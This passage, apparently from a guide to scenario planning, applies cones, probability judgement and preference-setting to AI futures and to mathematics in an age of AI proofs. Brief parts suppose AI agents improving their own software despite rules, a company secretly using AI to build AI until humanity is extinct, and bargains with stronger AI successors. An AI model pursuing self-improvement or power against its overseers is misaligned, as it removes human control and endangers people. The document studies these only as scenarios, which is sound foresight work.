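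Assessing 512 scenarios one by one would be impractical, so the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers to rule out. Excluding one pair removes a quarter of the combinations (128), and excluding one triplet removes an eighth. The Centre describes four checks for ruling out combinations in this way.

| Combination ruled out | Reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable way to align very capable AI with its developers' goals | Less relevant, because weaker AI makes misalignment less dangerous |
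| An escalating US–China AI race, but no automated AI research | Implausible, because governments would not see enough at stake |
| One developer at least a year ahead, a narrow US lead over China, and no international agreement | Inconsistent, because leads of both sizes cannot exist together |
| Powerful models that anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse | Plausible, but less useful to policymakers |

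Applying all four checks leaves 210 of the 512 combinations. The team then grouped these into about ten storylines by discussing which differences would matter to a policymaker. This grouping relied on judgment, and so did all the checks except the third, which is a matter of logic.

The Centre's descriptions of two checks also contain errors. Its explanation of the third treats a narrow US lead as at least a year, but its own definition says less than a year. With the correct definition, the check works for an American front-runner but wrongly excludes a Chinese one, since a US developer that is behind is also "less than 1 year ahead". For the fourth, the Centre prints the code for downloadable models *with* inadequate guardrails, which would delete the misuse scenarios it wanted to keep. These may only be slips in the write-up, but they are easy to make with long strings of ones and zeros.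 Running a future that should survive through the checks by hand can help catch them.

A subtler problem is that the first check, taken literally, leaves only those slow-progress worlds in which somebody has solved alignment. If a factor stops mattering in some worlds, it is safer to merge the two versions than to delete one.

Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the scenarios. For example, the team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long stand-off was also credible, so the final version has both endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the five final scenarios: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. Each has more than one ending, and the Centre deliberately gave none of them a probability.

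The scenarios describe events year by year, so readers can already compare them with what happened. In The Plateau, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, but the time horizons METR measures were actually doubling every few months by then. The Plateau could still be worth studying, but a group using it today would need to move the stall to a later date and find a new reason for it.

### From extreme worlds to a desired future

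*Advancing a Responsible Future Quantum Internet* (van der Enden, Profitiliotis and Croese, 2025) reports on workshops in which more than 50 people imagined what the quantum internet, a planned network for linking quantum computers, might be like in 2050. The project gathered nearly 200 signs of change, sorted them into 14 themes, and chose two uncorrelated uncertainties. Combining the extremes of these uncertainties produced four worlds, which matched Dator's four archetypes.

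Almost 40 participants then worked in eight groups. Each group took one world and considered how the quantum internet would affect either energy or healthcare there, including its harms. The group also recommended actions for 2024 that would steer that world toward an acceptable future. Van der Enden and colleagues used these discussions to list 18 outcomes that together spell out a desired future.

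The three authors compared the list with ten published principles for responsible quantum innovation and found that it did poorly on two, intellectual property and the prevention of harmful uses. One of the 18 outcomes, a secure worldwide quantum internet, would also give criminals a secure way to communicate. The groups had discussed undetectable crime while exploring the extreme worlds, yet the desired future did not address it. The study suggests that people in the field avoid talking about misuse because they fear it would damage the technology's reputation. This is plausible because all the participants worked in or around quantum technology, although only the authors did the scoring. A simple safeguard would be to write down every harm that comes up in the extreme worlds and check the desired future against that list.

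### What extremes reveal, and what they miss

Pushing a trend to its extreme is useful partly because it exposes assumptions. For example, mathematicians have generally been able to assume that whoever proves a theorem can explain it. If AI proved every theorem, that assumption would no longer be safe, and someone would have to ask who will explain them.

Pushing trends to their extremes can also separate causes that now occur together. AI is producing more results, and people are probably explaining a smaller share of them, so it is hard to tell which change causes a given problem. The grid below separates the two changes.

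| | People can explain every result | People can explain no result |
|---|---|---|
| **Present number of results** | Mathematics as most people would like it | A few important proofs that nobody can follow |
| **A hundred times as many** | A flood of results, all of them explained | A flood of results that nobody understands |

If a problem appears in both right-hand corners but in neither left-hand corner, it is caused by the missing explanations rather than the number of results, so limiting submissions would do little to solve it.

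Third, extremes mark the boundaries of what the group will consider. Alberta CoLab's *Cone of Plausibility* uses the example of health care, where the boundaries might be that the public pays for all of it or none of it, with every mixed system in between. But bounding the trends does not necessarily bound the harm, and simple mathematics can show when it does.

Let v be the number of results, scaled so that 0 is the present and 1 is a hundred times as many. Let x be the share of results that nobody can explain, from 0 to 1. Each possible future is then a point in a square. Suppose the harm h is the total number of unexplained results, which never falls as either v or x increases. Then for any point in the square:

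h(x, v) ≤ h(1, v) ≤ h(1, 1)

The worst case is therefore at a corner, and a group that examines all four corners will find it. This is also true if harm falls along one of the axes, as long as it never changes direction.

Other harms do change direction. Suppose each result relies on one earlier result, and whether people can explain one has no bearing on whether they can explain the other. If people can explain a share x of all results, the share that they can explain but that rely on something unexplained is x(1 − x). People mistakenly think they understand these results. There are none when people can explain nothing or everything, but when people can explain half of all results, they make up a quarter of the total. A group that looked only at the four corners would conclude that this problem did not exist.

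Looking at the midpoint as well may not be enough. If each result relies on ten earlier ones, the share becomes (1 − x)(1 − (1 − x)¹⁰), which is about 50 per cent at the midpoint but peaks at about 72 per cent when x is 0.21. So the false sense of understanding would be worst when people could explain almost four-fifths of all results and probably thought they had nearly finished. The model is crude, but it shows how a bad period can come late in a transition to a good future.

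For each trend, the group should ask whether the harm could rise and then fall before the trend reaches its limit. Where it could, the group should describe at least one intermediate state, and preferably the whole transition. Describing intermediate states for every trend soon becomes impossible. For example, adding a midpoint to each of the Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters would increase the number of combinations from 512 (2⁹) to 19,683 (3⁹).

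Yes-or-no parameters can hide intermediate states that matter. The Centre's threshold for automated AI research is a threefold speedup. METR's assessment of Anthropic estimated a speedup of about twofold, mostly because of AI. That would still count as a "no", the same as if AI had made no difference. The Centre's year-by-year storylines partly make up for this, since they have to pass through the intermediate states.

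A less mathematical objection is that discussions can swing between utopia and dystopia and ignore everything else. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) calls this "the half pipe of doom", a phrase borrowed from the biologist Drew Endy. Extreme stories are more memorable than moderate ones, so a group risks this even if it has done its analysis well. This is a good reason to write up the intermediate futures as vividly as the extreme ones.

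### Two futures for mathematics

These two invented futures are in the bottom corners of the grid. Both are set in 2040, when AI systems prove a million theorems a year and a program checks every proof. Keeping the number of theorems the same makes it easier to see what difference explanation makes.

In the first future, nobody understands the vast majority of published results. A doctoral student needs a limit on the errors in her climate model. She types in the statement and eleven minutes later receives a 400,000-line proof, which she cites without opening. Her examiners ask whether the statement matches her model, but nobody asks why it is true. Engineers love this system because questions that once took years now take minutes. Then a bank discovers that the theorem behind its encryption defines "random" slightly differently than its software does. The proof is still correct, but the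 bank has to ask an AI system whether the difference matters and accept the answer, because there is nobody else to ask.

In the second future, every published result comes with an explanation that people can test. Three mathematicians study the explanation, put it away, and answer questions it did not cover, such as which assumption they could drop, what goes wrong without it, and how they would prove a slightly different case. The journal publishes the result if at least two of them succeed. The student waits four months for her theorem, but when her model fails at high altitudes, she can see which assumption did not hold. If there are 100,000 mathematicians, each has to test 30 explanations a year, which takes six working weeks at one day per explanation. Some true theorems never pass, and a hospital has been waiting two years for one of them.

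The first future extends trends that are already strong. The second has some links to the present, but they are weaker. One team has already compressed the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026, and conference organisers are changing what they accept. The second future also depends on explanations that a specialist can absorb in a day, and nobody has shown that these are possible for the hardest proofs.

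Because of the hidden gaps, the two extremes need a third future between them. In this future, journals in 2035 have tested explanations for about four-fifths of all results, and readers treat any explained theorem as safe to build on. But under the ten-result model, about ten in eleven explained theorems rely directly on at least one result that nobody can explain.

### Signs of a bad what-if future

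Four faults are common, and a group can usually repair them in a few minutes once somebody has noticed.

- The future has no link to a present trend. If mathematicians wake up one day able to read each other's minds, the story may be entertaining, but there is nothing in the present to study or change. The group should name the trend it is extending and sketch a path from today.
- Only one thing has changed. In a story where AI proves every theorem in 2040 but universities still hire, teach and examine exactly as they do now, the group has skipped most of the work. It should ask who would lose their job, who would pay, and what people would do instead.
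- It is a forecast in disguise. "By 2036, AI will write 95 per cent of mathematics papers" invites an argument about whether the figure should be 80. It becomes a what-if future when the group supposes that it has happened and asks what else would have to be true.
- Nobody would dispute it. Everyone can agree that AI will help with routine work while human creativity remains important, so the statement reveals no assumptions and forces no choices. If nobody in the room finds a future objectionable or hard to believe, the group has probably not pushed its trends far enough.

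## Judging how plausible and how probable each future is

Once a group has a set of what-if futures, it has to decide where each one belongs in the cone. It judges plausibility by asking whether any causal path to that future is consistent with present knowledge, and probability by asking how likely events are to follow such a path.

One path is enough to make a future plausible. The probability of a future F is the total for all the paths that lead to it, provided that no two of them can happen together:

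P(F) = P(path 1) + P(path 2) + … + P(path n)

A convincing story therefore shows that a future is plausible, but the story's probability is only a minimum for the probability of that future. A future can be probable even when each path to it is unlikely. Suppose there are six ways for mathematicians to lose track of why their theorems are true, each with a 10 per cent chance, and no two can happen together. The chance of losing track is then 60 per cent.

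### Whether to use probabilities at all

Some scenario planners refuse to judge how probable a future is. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes the Oxford school of scenario planning, in which a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". They argue that people need scenarios most under deep uncertainty, when nobody can judge what is probable. The scenarios are meant to challenge the "ghost scenario", the assumptions about the future that managers already hold.

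At Unum Limited, a British provider of employee insurance, the executives' ghost scenario mostly extended current trends, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. Workshop groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale. They then mapped a sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a set of outcomes by 2040. If the organisers had asked for probabilities at that point, many participants would probably have returned to the assumptions they had come to question.

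Forecasters reply that without numbers nobody can set priorities or learn from mistakes. If one threat has a 2 per cent chance and another has a 40 per cent chance, calling both "plausible" hides the most useful fact about them. In a master class published by Edge in 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that pundits say "may" and "could" so often that nobody, including the pundits, can score their claims.

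One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used to compare forecasters. For a yes-or-no question it is:

B = 2(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty.

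The case for learning from scores is much stronger over months than over decades. Questions in that tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) returned to questions from 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully scored until 2022. In their preprint, *Long range subjective probability*, they explain that they chose national borders and countries' nuclear status because these change slowly and have known antecedents, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. Even so, accuracy declined with time, and it fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage even at short range. AI changes far more quickly than borders do, and anyone who gives a probability for an outcome in mathematics in 2040 will wait about 14 years for a score.

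When choosing research, it is probably best to judge whether a distant future is plausible as a whole and estimate probabilities for the nearer events it depends on. A group may still want a rough probability for a 2040 scenario to compare priorities, but it shouldn't expect to learn much from whether that estimate proves right or wrong.

### How detail makes a story seem likelier

Numbers have a trap of their own. Suppose the future in which every published theorem has a tested explanation depends on five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance. The chance that all five happen is:

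0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A person who finds every step likely may be surprised that the whole story is unlikely. No single step has more than a 20 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that at least one fails is 67 per cent.

The steps in a real story are rarely independent. If the same reformers are responsible for all five, success with one makes the others more likely, and the joint probability could be as high as 80 per cent. If the steps depend on the same limited money, it could be far below 33 per cent. The group should therefore estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those estimates.

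Adding a step to a story can never make it more probable, however the steps are related, because P(A and B) is at most P(B). Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break this rule, and called the error the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman named Linda to 142 students as outspoken, very bright and deeply concerned with social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

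Misreading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" may explain some of the students' errors, but probably not most of them. When Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent of a new group of 75 still rated the feminist version higher.

Their experiments with scenarios are more relevant here, and avoid this problem because each person saw only one version. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Half of them gave an average of 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others gave 3.1 per cent to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. That July, the psychologists ran a similar test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14 per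 cent chance to the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations. Another group gave 0.47 per cent to such a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

The invasion made the second story more convincing because it gave a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely an effect would be given its cause, and that the answer raises their estimate of the chance of both happening.

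Concrete detail makes what-if futures useful. The student with her 400,000-line proof and the bank with its faulty encryption help readers see what a world without explanations would involve, but they also make that world feel more likely than it is. Before estimating its probability, the group should reduce the story to the claim it cares about, such as "nobody can explain most of the theorems published in 2040".

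Asking for counts instead of percentages may also help. In a question about a health survey, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 per cent made the error. The error rate fell to 11 per cent among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A group could ask, "Out of 100 futures that start from today, in how many does this happen?" Imaginary futures are harder to count than men in a survey, though, so the improvement may be smaller.

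### Probabilities that add up to more than one

A group can misjudge probabilities by imagining many scenarios, even if nobody overrates any single one. When people estimate the probabilities of specific versions of an outcome, the total is often higher than their estimate for the outcome as a whole. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. The best-known example with scenarios comes from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book's main study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014).

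Tetlock also had experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for events that did not occur. "Foxes" (Tetlock's term for open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas) who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, dismissed the strange scenarios and did better.

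Probabilities that total more than 100 per cent are an error only when the futures exclude one another. "AI proves a million theorems a year" and "people can explain every published theorem" could both come true, so a group could reasonably give each 60 per cent. Before adding probabilities, the group needs to define outcomes that don't overlap, including one that covers everything it has not imagined.

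If the total is still too high, the group can scale every estimate down by the same proportion. For example, if four exclusive outcomes get 60, 40, 35 and 23 per cent, the total is 158, and dividing each estimate by 1.58 gives 38, 25, 22 and 15. The estimates then add up to 100, but their relative sizes may still be wrong, because people may have overestimated vivid outcomes more than dull ones. It is better to show people the total and ask them to revise their own estimates, and to use division only if they can't.

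Training in scenarios can slightly improve forecasting accuracy. In a forecasting tournament, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to about 45 minutes of scenario training, about 45 minutes of probability training, or no training. The scenario module taught people to imagine more possibilities, but also to make sure their probabilities didn't add up to more than one. The probability module taught them to average several estimates and look for a reference class (a set of similar past cases). Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training did more. For people working alone, the average Brier score (lower is better) in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. A warning about totals takes only a minute to give, though the gains were small and the experiment can't show which part of the scenario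 module produced them.

Scenarios can also help after the outcome is known. Tetlock recommends imagining how things could have turned out differently, because it reminds people how uncertain they were beforehand. A group reviewing its old estimates in 2028 could do this to avoid assuming that the outcome had been obvious.

### Four AI scenarios with forecasts attached

An early attempt to combine scenarios with probabilities for AI took place in 2023, when the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a two-day workshop. The organisers wrote four futures for 2030, based on how fast AI would advance, how many developers would lead, and whether companies and countries would cooperate:

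- Society deliberately stops AI at about the level of GPT-4 or GPT-5.
- An international body controls a single superintelligent system for the public good.
- People hand more and more decisions to AI systems they do not understand, and the human population begins to fall.
- A company secretly uses AI to build better AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

Experts listed and ranked the developments that would push the world towards each future. The organisers then turned the most important 20 or so into forecasting questions, many of which asked how likely a development was if governments adopted a certain policy and how likely it was if they didn't. About 20 people took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. Metaculus published the median answers but gave no probability for any of the four futures, so the futures only had to be plausible and the forecasts applied to the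 developments behind them.

The participants thought AI agents had a 90 per cent chance of improving the software around their own models if nothing prevented it. With rules to stop agents from calling those models for this purpose, the chance fell to 67 per cent. But they gave such rules only a 7 per cent chance by 2027. Combining these figures gives the overall chance of self-improvement:

0.07 × 0.67 + 0.93 × 0.90 ≈ 0.88

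If a campaign raised the chance of the rules from 7 to 17 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 86 per cent. Forecasters want this kind of comparison, and a plausible story alone can't provide it. However, the calculation is right only if the rules themselves cause the whole 23-point difference. Governments might be more likely to adopt them after a frightening accident, and the accident could also make developers more careful. The participants expected accidents to affect regulation. They gave US limits on computing power for AI training a 30 per cent chance by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, and 10 per cent otherwise.

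They also thought such a catastrophe was 80 per cent likely by 2030. To interpret that figure, readers need to know that the definition required only a disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from one of five major powers to express public concern. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median was 2 per cent.

Some of the forecasts can already be checked. The participants gave a 45 per cent chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027. Freely downloadable models have since far surpassed it, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.605, slightly worse than the 0.5 that a 50 per cent forecast would have received. One score is weak evidence, but a few dozen would show whether the group tended to underestimate AI. Because so few people contributed to each forecast, Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.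 Later AI scenario projects have also attached forecasting questions to their futures.

### What critics say about the cone

One criticism of scenario cones is that they start from a single point, as though everyone shared the same present. Mathematicians at an AI company may already rely on proofs that nobody has read, while a lecturer at a small college may never have seen one. The simplest remedy is to draw a separate cone for each group and compare them. If two cones put the same future in different classes, the disagreement is worth investigating.

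The smooth sides of a cone also suggest gradual change. In their revised version, Gall and colleagues draw crooked paths, several of which can lead to the same future, and put wild cards at the sharpest turns. One path crosses the outer boundary to a "black swan", an improbable event with very large effects. They also mark an "unknown unknown" with no path to it, because nobody can anticipate how it would come about. The cone widens ever faster because each point on a path opens up further possibilities. Time still runs only from left to right, which they accept as a limitation of the diagram.

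Their cone leaves out the single most likely future. They quote Herman Kahn's remark that "the most likely future isn't", and the five-step story supports it. Five steps that can each succeed or fail have 32 possible combinations. Success in all five is the most likely combination, but it probably won't happen. A group using the revised cone should still draw in its baseline, labelled as an extrapolation.

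Sharp borders between the classes are harder to defend. Gall and colleagues make the outer boundary porous, so that ideas once judged preposterous can move inside it, but the border around the probable also needs care. If "probable" means more than a 50 per cent chance, two futures that exclude each other can't both be probable. For three such futures to be probable, the threshold must be below one in three. The group should state its threshold and write the estimated range beside each future, so that nobody overstates the difference between 49 and 51 per cent.

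The most serious criticism of the futures cone is political. *Re-dimensionalizing the Futures Cone*, by Merzbacher and Carpenter-Urquhart, notes that critics say the cone favours dominant ideas about what is probable. The paper proposes a model with many dimensions, in which different worldviews produce distinct but overlapping sets of futures. It also points to the Entangled Time Tree, an alternative by Terry and colleagues (2024) that draws on Indigenous ideas of time. The worry is understandable for AI, because the companies that publish many of the forecasts also build the systems and profit when people believe progress is inevitable.

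More dimensions would show more of the disagreement but would be hard to draw on a whiteboard. A smaller change that would help somewhat is to label each probable future with the people who consider it probable and their evidence. Gall and colleagues already label preferable futures with the group that prefers them and the group's reasons. Scoring forecasts against what happens also helps, because a junior researcher's forecast then counts as much as an executive's. But scoring can't correct for who chose the questions, so people outside the dominant group also need a say in choosing them.

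### Placing a future in the cone

Before placing a future in the scenario cone, the group writes down a claim that somebody could check later and the path that leads to it. One such claim is "By the end of 2028, at least one respected mathematics journal publishes a theorem only after readers have passed a test on its explanation." The table breaks one path into four links. The ranges are invented, and each assumes that the links above it hold.

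| Link | How to test it now | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The editors of an existing journal adopt the rule | Ask editors what would persuade them | 40–70% |
| Authors can explain most AI proofs well enough for readers to pass | Try it with 20 recent proofs | 30–60% |
| Enough mathematicians agree to take the tests | Invite a sample and count who accepts | 50–80% |
| The journal keeps the rule when authors go elsewhere | Study journals that have tightened their rules before | 50–80% |

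Then the group tests each link, starting with plausibility. If a link contradicts what people know about how the world works, the group rejects this path and looks for another. If no link does, the future is plausible, however low the probabilities are.

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives 3 per cent, and multiplying the high ends gives 27 per cent. The range is wide partly because it allows for the group being too hopeful, or too gloomy, about all four links at once. The group should then add the chance of reaching the same future by other paths, such as a new journal founded for explained results. It should also check the answer against a reference class. If journals have hardly ever adopted such a demanding rule within two years, even 27 per cent is probably too high. Unless the other paths add much, this future is plausible but not probable.

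Finally, the group records who disagrees and why. People should write down their estimates privately before discussing them, so that the first speaker doesn't influence everyone else's estimates. They should still discuss them, because Mellers and colleagues found that teams forecast more accurately than people working alone. If five members estimate 10, 10, 15, 20 and 70 per cent, the median is 15, but the person who said 70 may know an editor who is already drafting the rule, and the group should record that reason with the number.

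Tetlock and colleagues propose that when discussion doesn't settle a disagreement, rival schools of thought negotiate bets with their reputations at stake. The optimist and the sceptics could agree in advance how the result of the trial with 20 proofs would change their estimates. If readers pass on fewer than six explanations, the optimist would lower the estimate to 30 per cent. If they pass on more than 12, the sceptics would raise theirs to 40 per cent.

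## Deciding which futures are preferable, and to whom

Two people can agree on how likely a future is and still disagree about whether they want it. The chance that a respected journal will require tested explanations by the end of 2028 may be 3 per cent or 27 per cent, but we can't tell from either figure whether the rule would be a good one. We can't judge this from trends either, since people work hard to reverse some of them.

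Preferences also enter the work before anyone discusses them. A group that measures the backlog of unexplained results has already assumed that explanation matters, so it should write down whose preferences it is using before it picks a research target.

There are three main ways to decide which futures are preferable. The researchers can state their own values, the people a future would affect can decide together, or the group can limit its aim to futures that people with very different values would accept. A dispute among mathematicians in September 2026 shows why the choice of method matters.

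### What mathematics is for

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduces in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

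The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies now use problems to benchmark their models, and often rush to announce the results without a proper write-up. The medallists see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop, although they accept that AI could also speed up genuine understanding.

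More than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 16 September. Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that mathematics faces a crisis, but not that it has one proper goal. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who work on problems in order to understand. He thinks this mixture has been good for the subject, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong.

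Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. He adds that if truths have value whether or not anyone understands them, people should welcome an AI that finds more of them. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, shares the medallists' view of understanding but thinks they are too easy on their own institutions. Departments have counted papers for decades, so it is odd to blame machines for producing results efficiently.

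Part of this dispute is about facts. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. The invented bank whose encryption relied on a slightly different definition of "random" had this problem. A group could test the claim by giving engineers machine-proved theorems, some with explanations and some without, and counting how often they apply one to a case it doesn't cover. If Cohn is right, an engineer who cares only about useful answers has a reason to want explanations too. The result would not change the mind of somebody who values understanding for its own sake, so it helps to find out early whether the group disagrees about facts or values.

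### Who gets to decide

The medallists used the first method, stating their own values and signing their names. It is fast, and everyone can see whose values they are. The declaration came from about a week of discussion, and Tao regretted that there had been no time for wider consultation. The method's weakness is that the people stating their values also have interests. Hindustan Times asks whether the mathematicians are arguing from fear for their own position, and doubts that humanity is worse off with the extra knowledge. The same suspicion applies to AI companies, which gain prestige from each solved problem, and to Nguyen, who works for one. An interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but the group should record the interest beside the argument.

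The Leiden Declaration, another statement on AI and mathematics, took longer to write. Its co-authors spent several months bringing together different points of view and reached consensus on the main points (Leiden University, 2026). Months of discussion can produce an agreement that a week can't, but somebody still has to choose whom to invite. The people who would use the theorems have a strong claim to be included. So do young mathematicians, because they may lose years of work in the present rush, a concern of Tao's that Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*.

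Critics of futures studies have asked for decades who gains and who loses when one group describes the future for everyone else. *The future as a public good*, a conceptual paper focused on Africa, puts this criticism in economic terms. A public good is something that nobody can stop others from using and that one person's use does not diminish. Imagining the future qualifies because anyone can do it as much as they like. But a profession can turn it into a club good by deciding who counts as an expert, and consultants can turn it into a private good by charging for it. Complicated methods exclude outsiders, and the experts then present their preferred future to everyone else as a target. One of the paper's examples is a vision of West Africa in 2020 that the OECD and the Club du Sahel, whose members were mostly Western countries, prepared in 1994. Western experts led the work.

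The same criticism applies to a workshop that uses scenario cones and morphological analysis. To address it, the paper proposes participatory action research, in which the people who will live with the results start the inquiry and carry it out as co-researchers. It recommends asking eight questions from the scholar Smith: what research people want, whom it is for, who will benefit, who will own it, what difference it will make, how anyone will know it was worthwhile, how people want it done, and who will do it.

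These questions can change a plan. Suppose a journal tests a rule that every proof needs an explanation. Senior mathematicians would gain a readable literature, but doctoral students might well end up writing most of the explanations for little credit. If so, the students should help design the trial. However, the paper has no field evidence that participation leads to better choices, and its vocabulary would keep out many of the people it is meant to include.

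*Hopeful Failure* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026), a small study, gives some idea of what participation can add. The researchers ran two workshops with a total of ten Black Americans, who had all used AI tools before, and asked them to imagine futures with and against AI from a hopeful point of view. Participants wrote three-part stories, with a different person writing each part and seeing only some of what the others had written, as in the Surrealist game Exquisite Corpse. In both workshops, they kept writing about AI breaking down and characters then discovering that they could manage by drawing on strengths they had neglected. The researchers conclude that the participants saw AI as useful but fallible, and cared about keeping their autonomy.

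Ten people are too few to show what Black Americans in general want, and asking them for hope probably made the endings happier. The stories also don't rank any futures. But they provide a test of whether people can still cope when the AI fails, which a group of AI researchers could easily overlook. In mathematics, this test would count in favour of a future where some people keep proving theorems themselves, even though AI is faster.

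### Futures that many people could accept

The third method is meant to avoid choosing between values. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of hopeful ideas about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a useful collection of candidates. AGI here means AI advanced enough to reshape the economy and society. The survey sorts the ideas into five clusters, each with serious unsolved problems.

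| Cluster | Main idea | A problem nobody has solved |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | AI makes people so much richer, and bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict | Preventing a last scramble for power before the abundance arrives |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and anyone can leave | Enforcing the right to leave against somebody far more powerful |
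| Waypoint futures | Humanity avoids permanent choices until it knows more | Deciding when it has reflected for long enough |
| Cosmic bargains | Humans accept a limited share of the universe in a deal with their AI successors | Giving a much stronger party a reason to make the deal and keep it |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster | Checking that the AI's answer is right |

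The clusters can be combined. For example, humanity could spend a long time at a waypoint and then agree to a cosmic bargain.

The survey also separates visions of a destination from visions of a process. A cosmic bargain is a destination, and it succeeds only if the parties reach the settlement. Liberal pluralism and waypoint futures are processes, which succeed as long as people can still correct their course, even if the resulting world looks unfamiliar. In mathematics, "every important AI proof has an explanation that a graduate student can follow" is a destination. A process might have journals and universities review what they reward every three years, with people from both ends of Gowers's spectrum taking part. Opponents can accept the process more easily because they don't first have to agree on what mathematics is for.

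Many arguments about these visions turn out to be about which risks people fear most, whether they expect attack or defence to be easier, and whether they think a capable enough reasoner could discover moral truths. People who most fear catastrophic misuse of AI tend to tolerate more concentrated power, while those who fear that somebody will lock in the wrong values want power spread out. The survey favours liberal pluralism and explains what would undermine that view, chiefly evidence that technology for defence and coordination won't be ready in time. This is a good model for researchers who state their own values. But the survey draws almost entirely on AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy, so a future that suits all five clusters may still be unacceptable to most of the world.

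Waypoint futures, which keep options open when people disagree, come closest to a general recipe for broad acceptance. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI could let people make commitments that bind indefinitely, so he wants to postpone decisions that nobody is yet wise enough to make, such as how to divide up resources in space. (He would also slow AI development if possible.) Where a decision can't wait, he suggests giving it an expiry date. Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Countries started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A journal could likewise adopt an explanation rule that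 lapses after three years unless the editors renew it.

A simple model shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the chance of making the right permanent choice now, q the chance after waiting, L the loss from a wrong choice, and D the cost of the delay. Waiting is better if:

(q − p) × L > D

If waiting raises the chance of being right from 60 to 80 per cent and a wrong choice would lose 100 units of value, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay itself loses no more than 20. The argument for waiting is strongest when the loss from a wrong choice is enormous, as it would be if someone irreversibly spread the wrong values across the universe.

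But the formula adds everyone's losses together, so it doesn't show who bears D. Postponing a choice leaves present arrangements in place, which favours the people who benefit from them. MacAskill observes that those who now hold the most political power are unlikely to want to gamble on a new world order. He counts this as a reason to think a slowdown is feasible, but people with little power could reasonably take it as a reason to be suspicious of one. In mathematics, a five-year pause on AI proofs would give human mathematicians time to adapt, but it would harm patients whose treatment depends on an unsolved problem. Postponing a reform of hiring rules would favour whoever benefits from counting papers. Keeping options open also requires somebody to lock in a rule, although a constitution that is difficult but possible to amend may be a fair compromise. A group that recommends waiting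 should therefore say who would lose from the delay and when it would end.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

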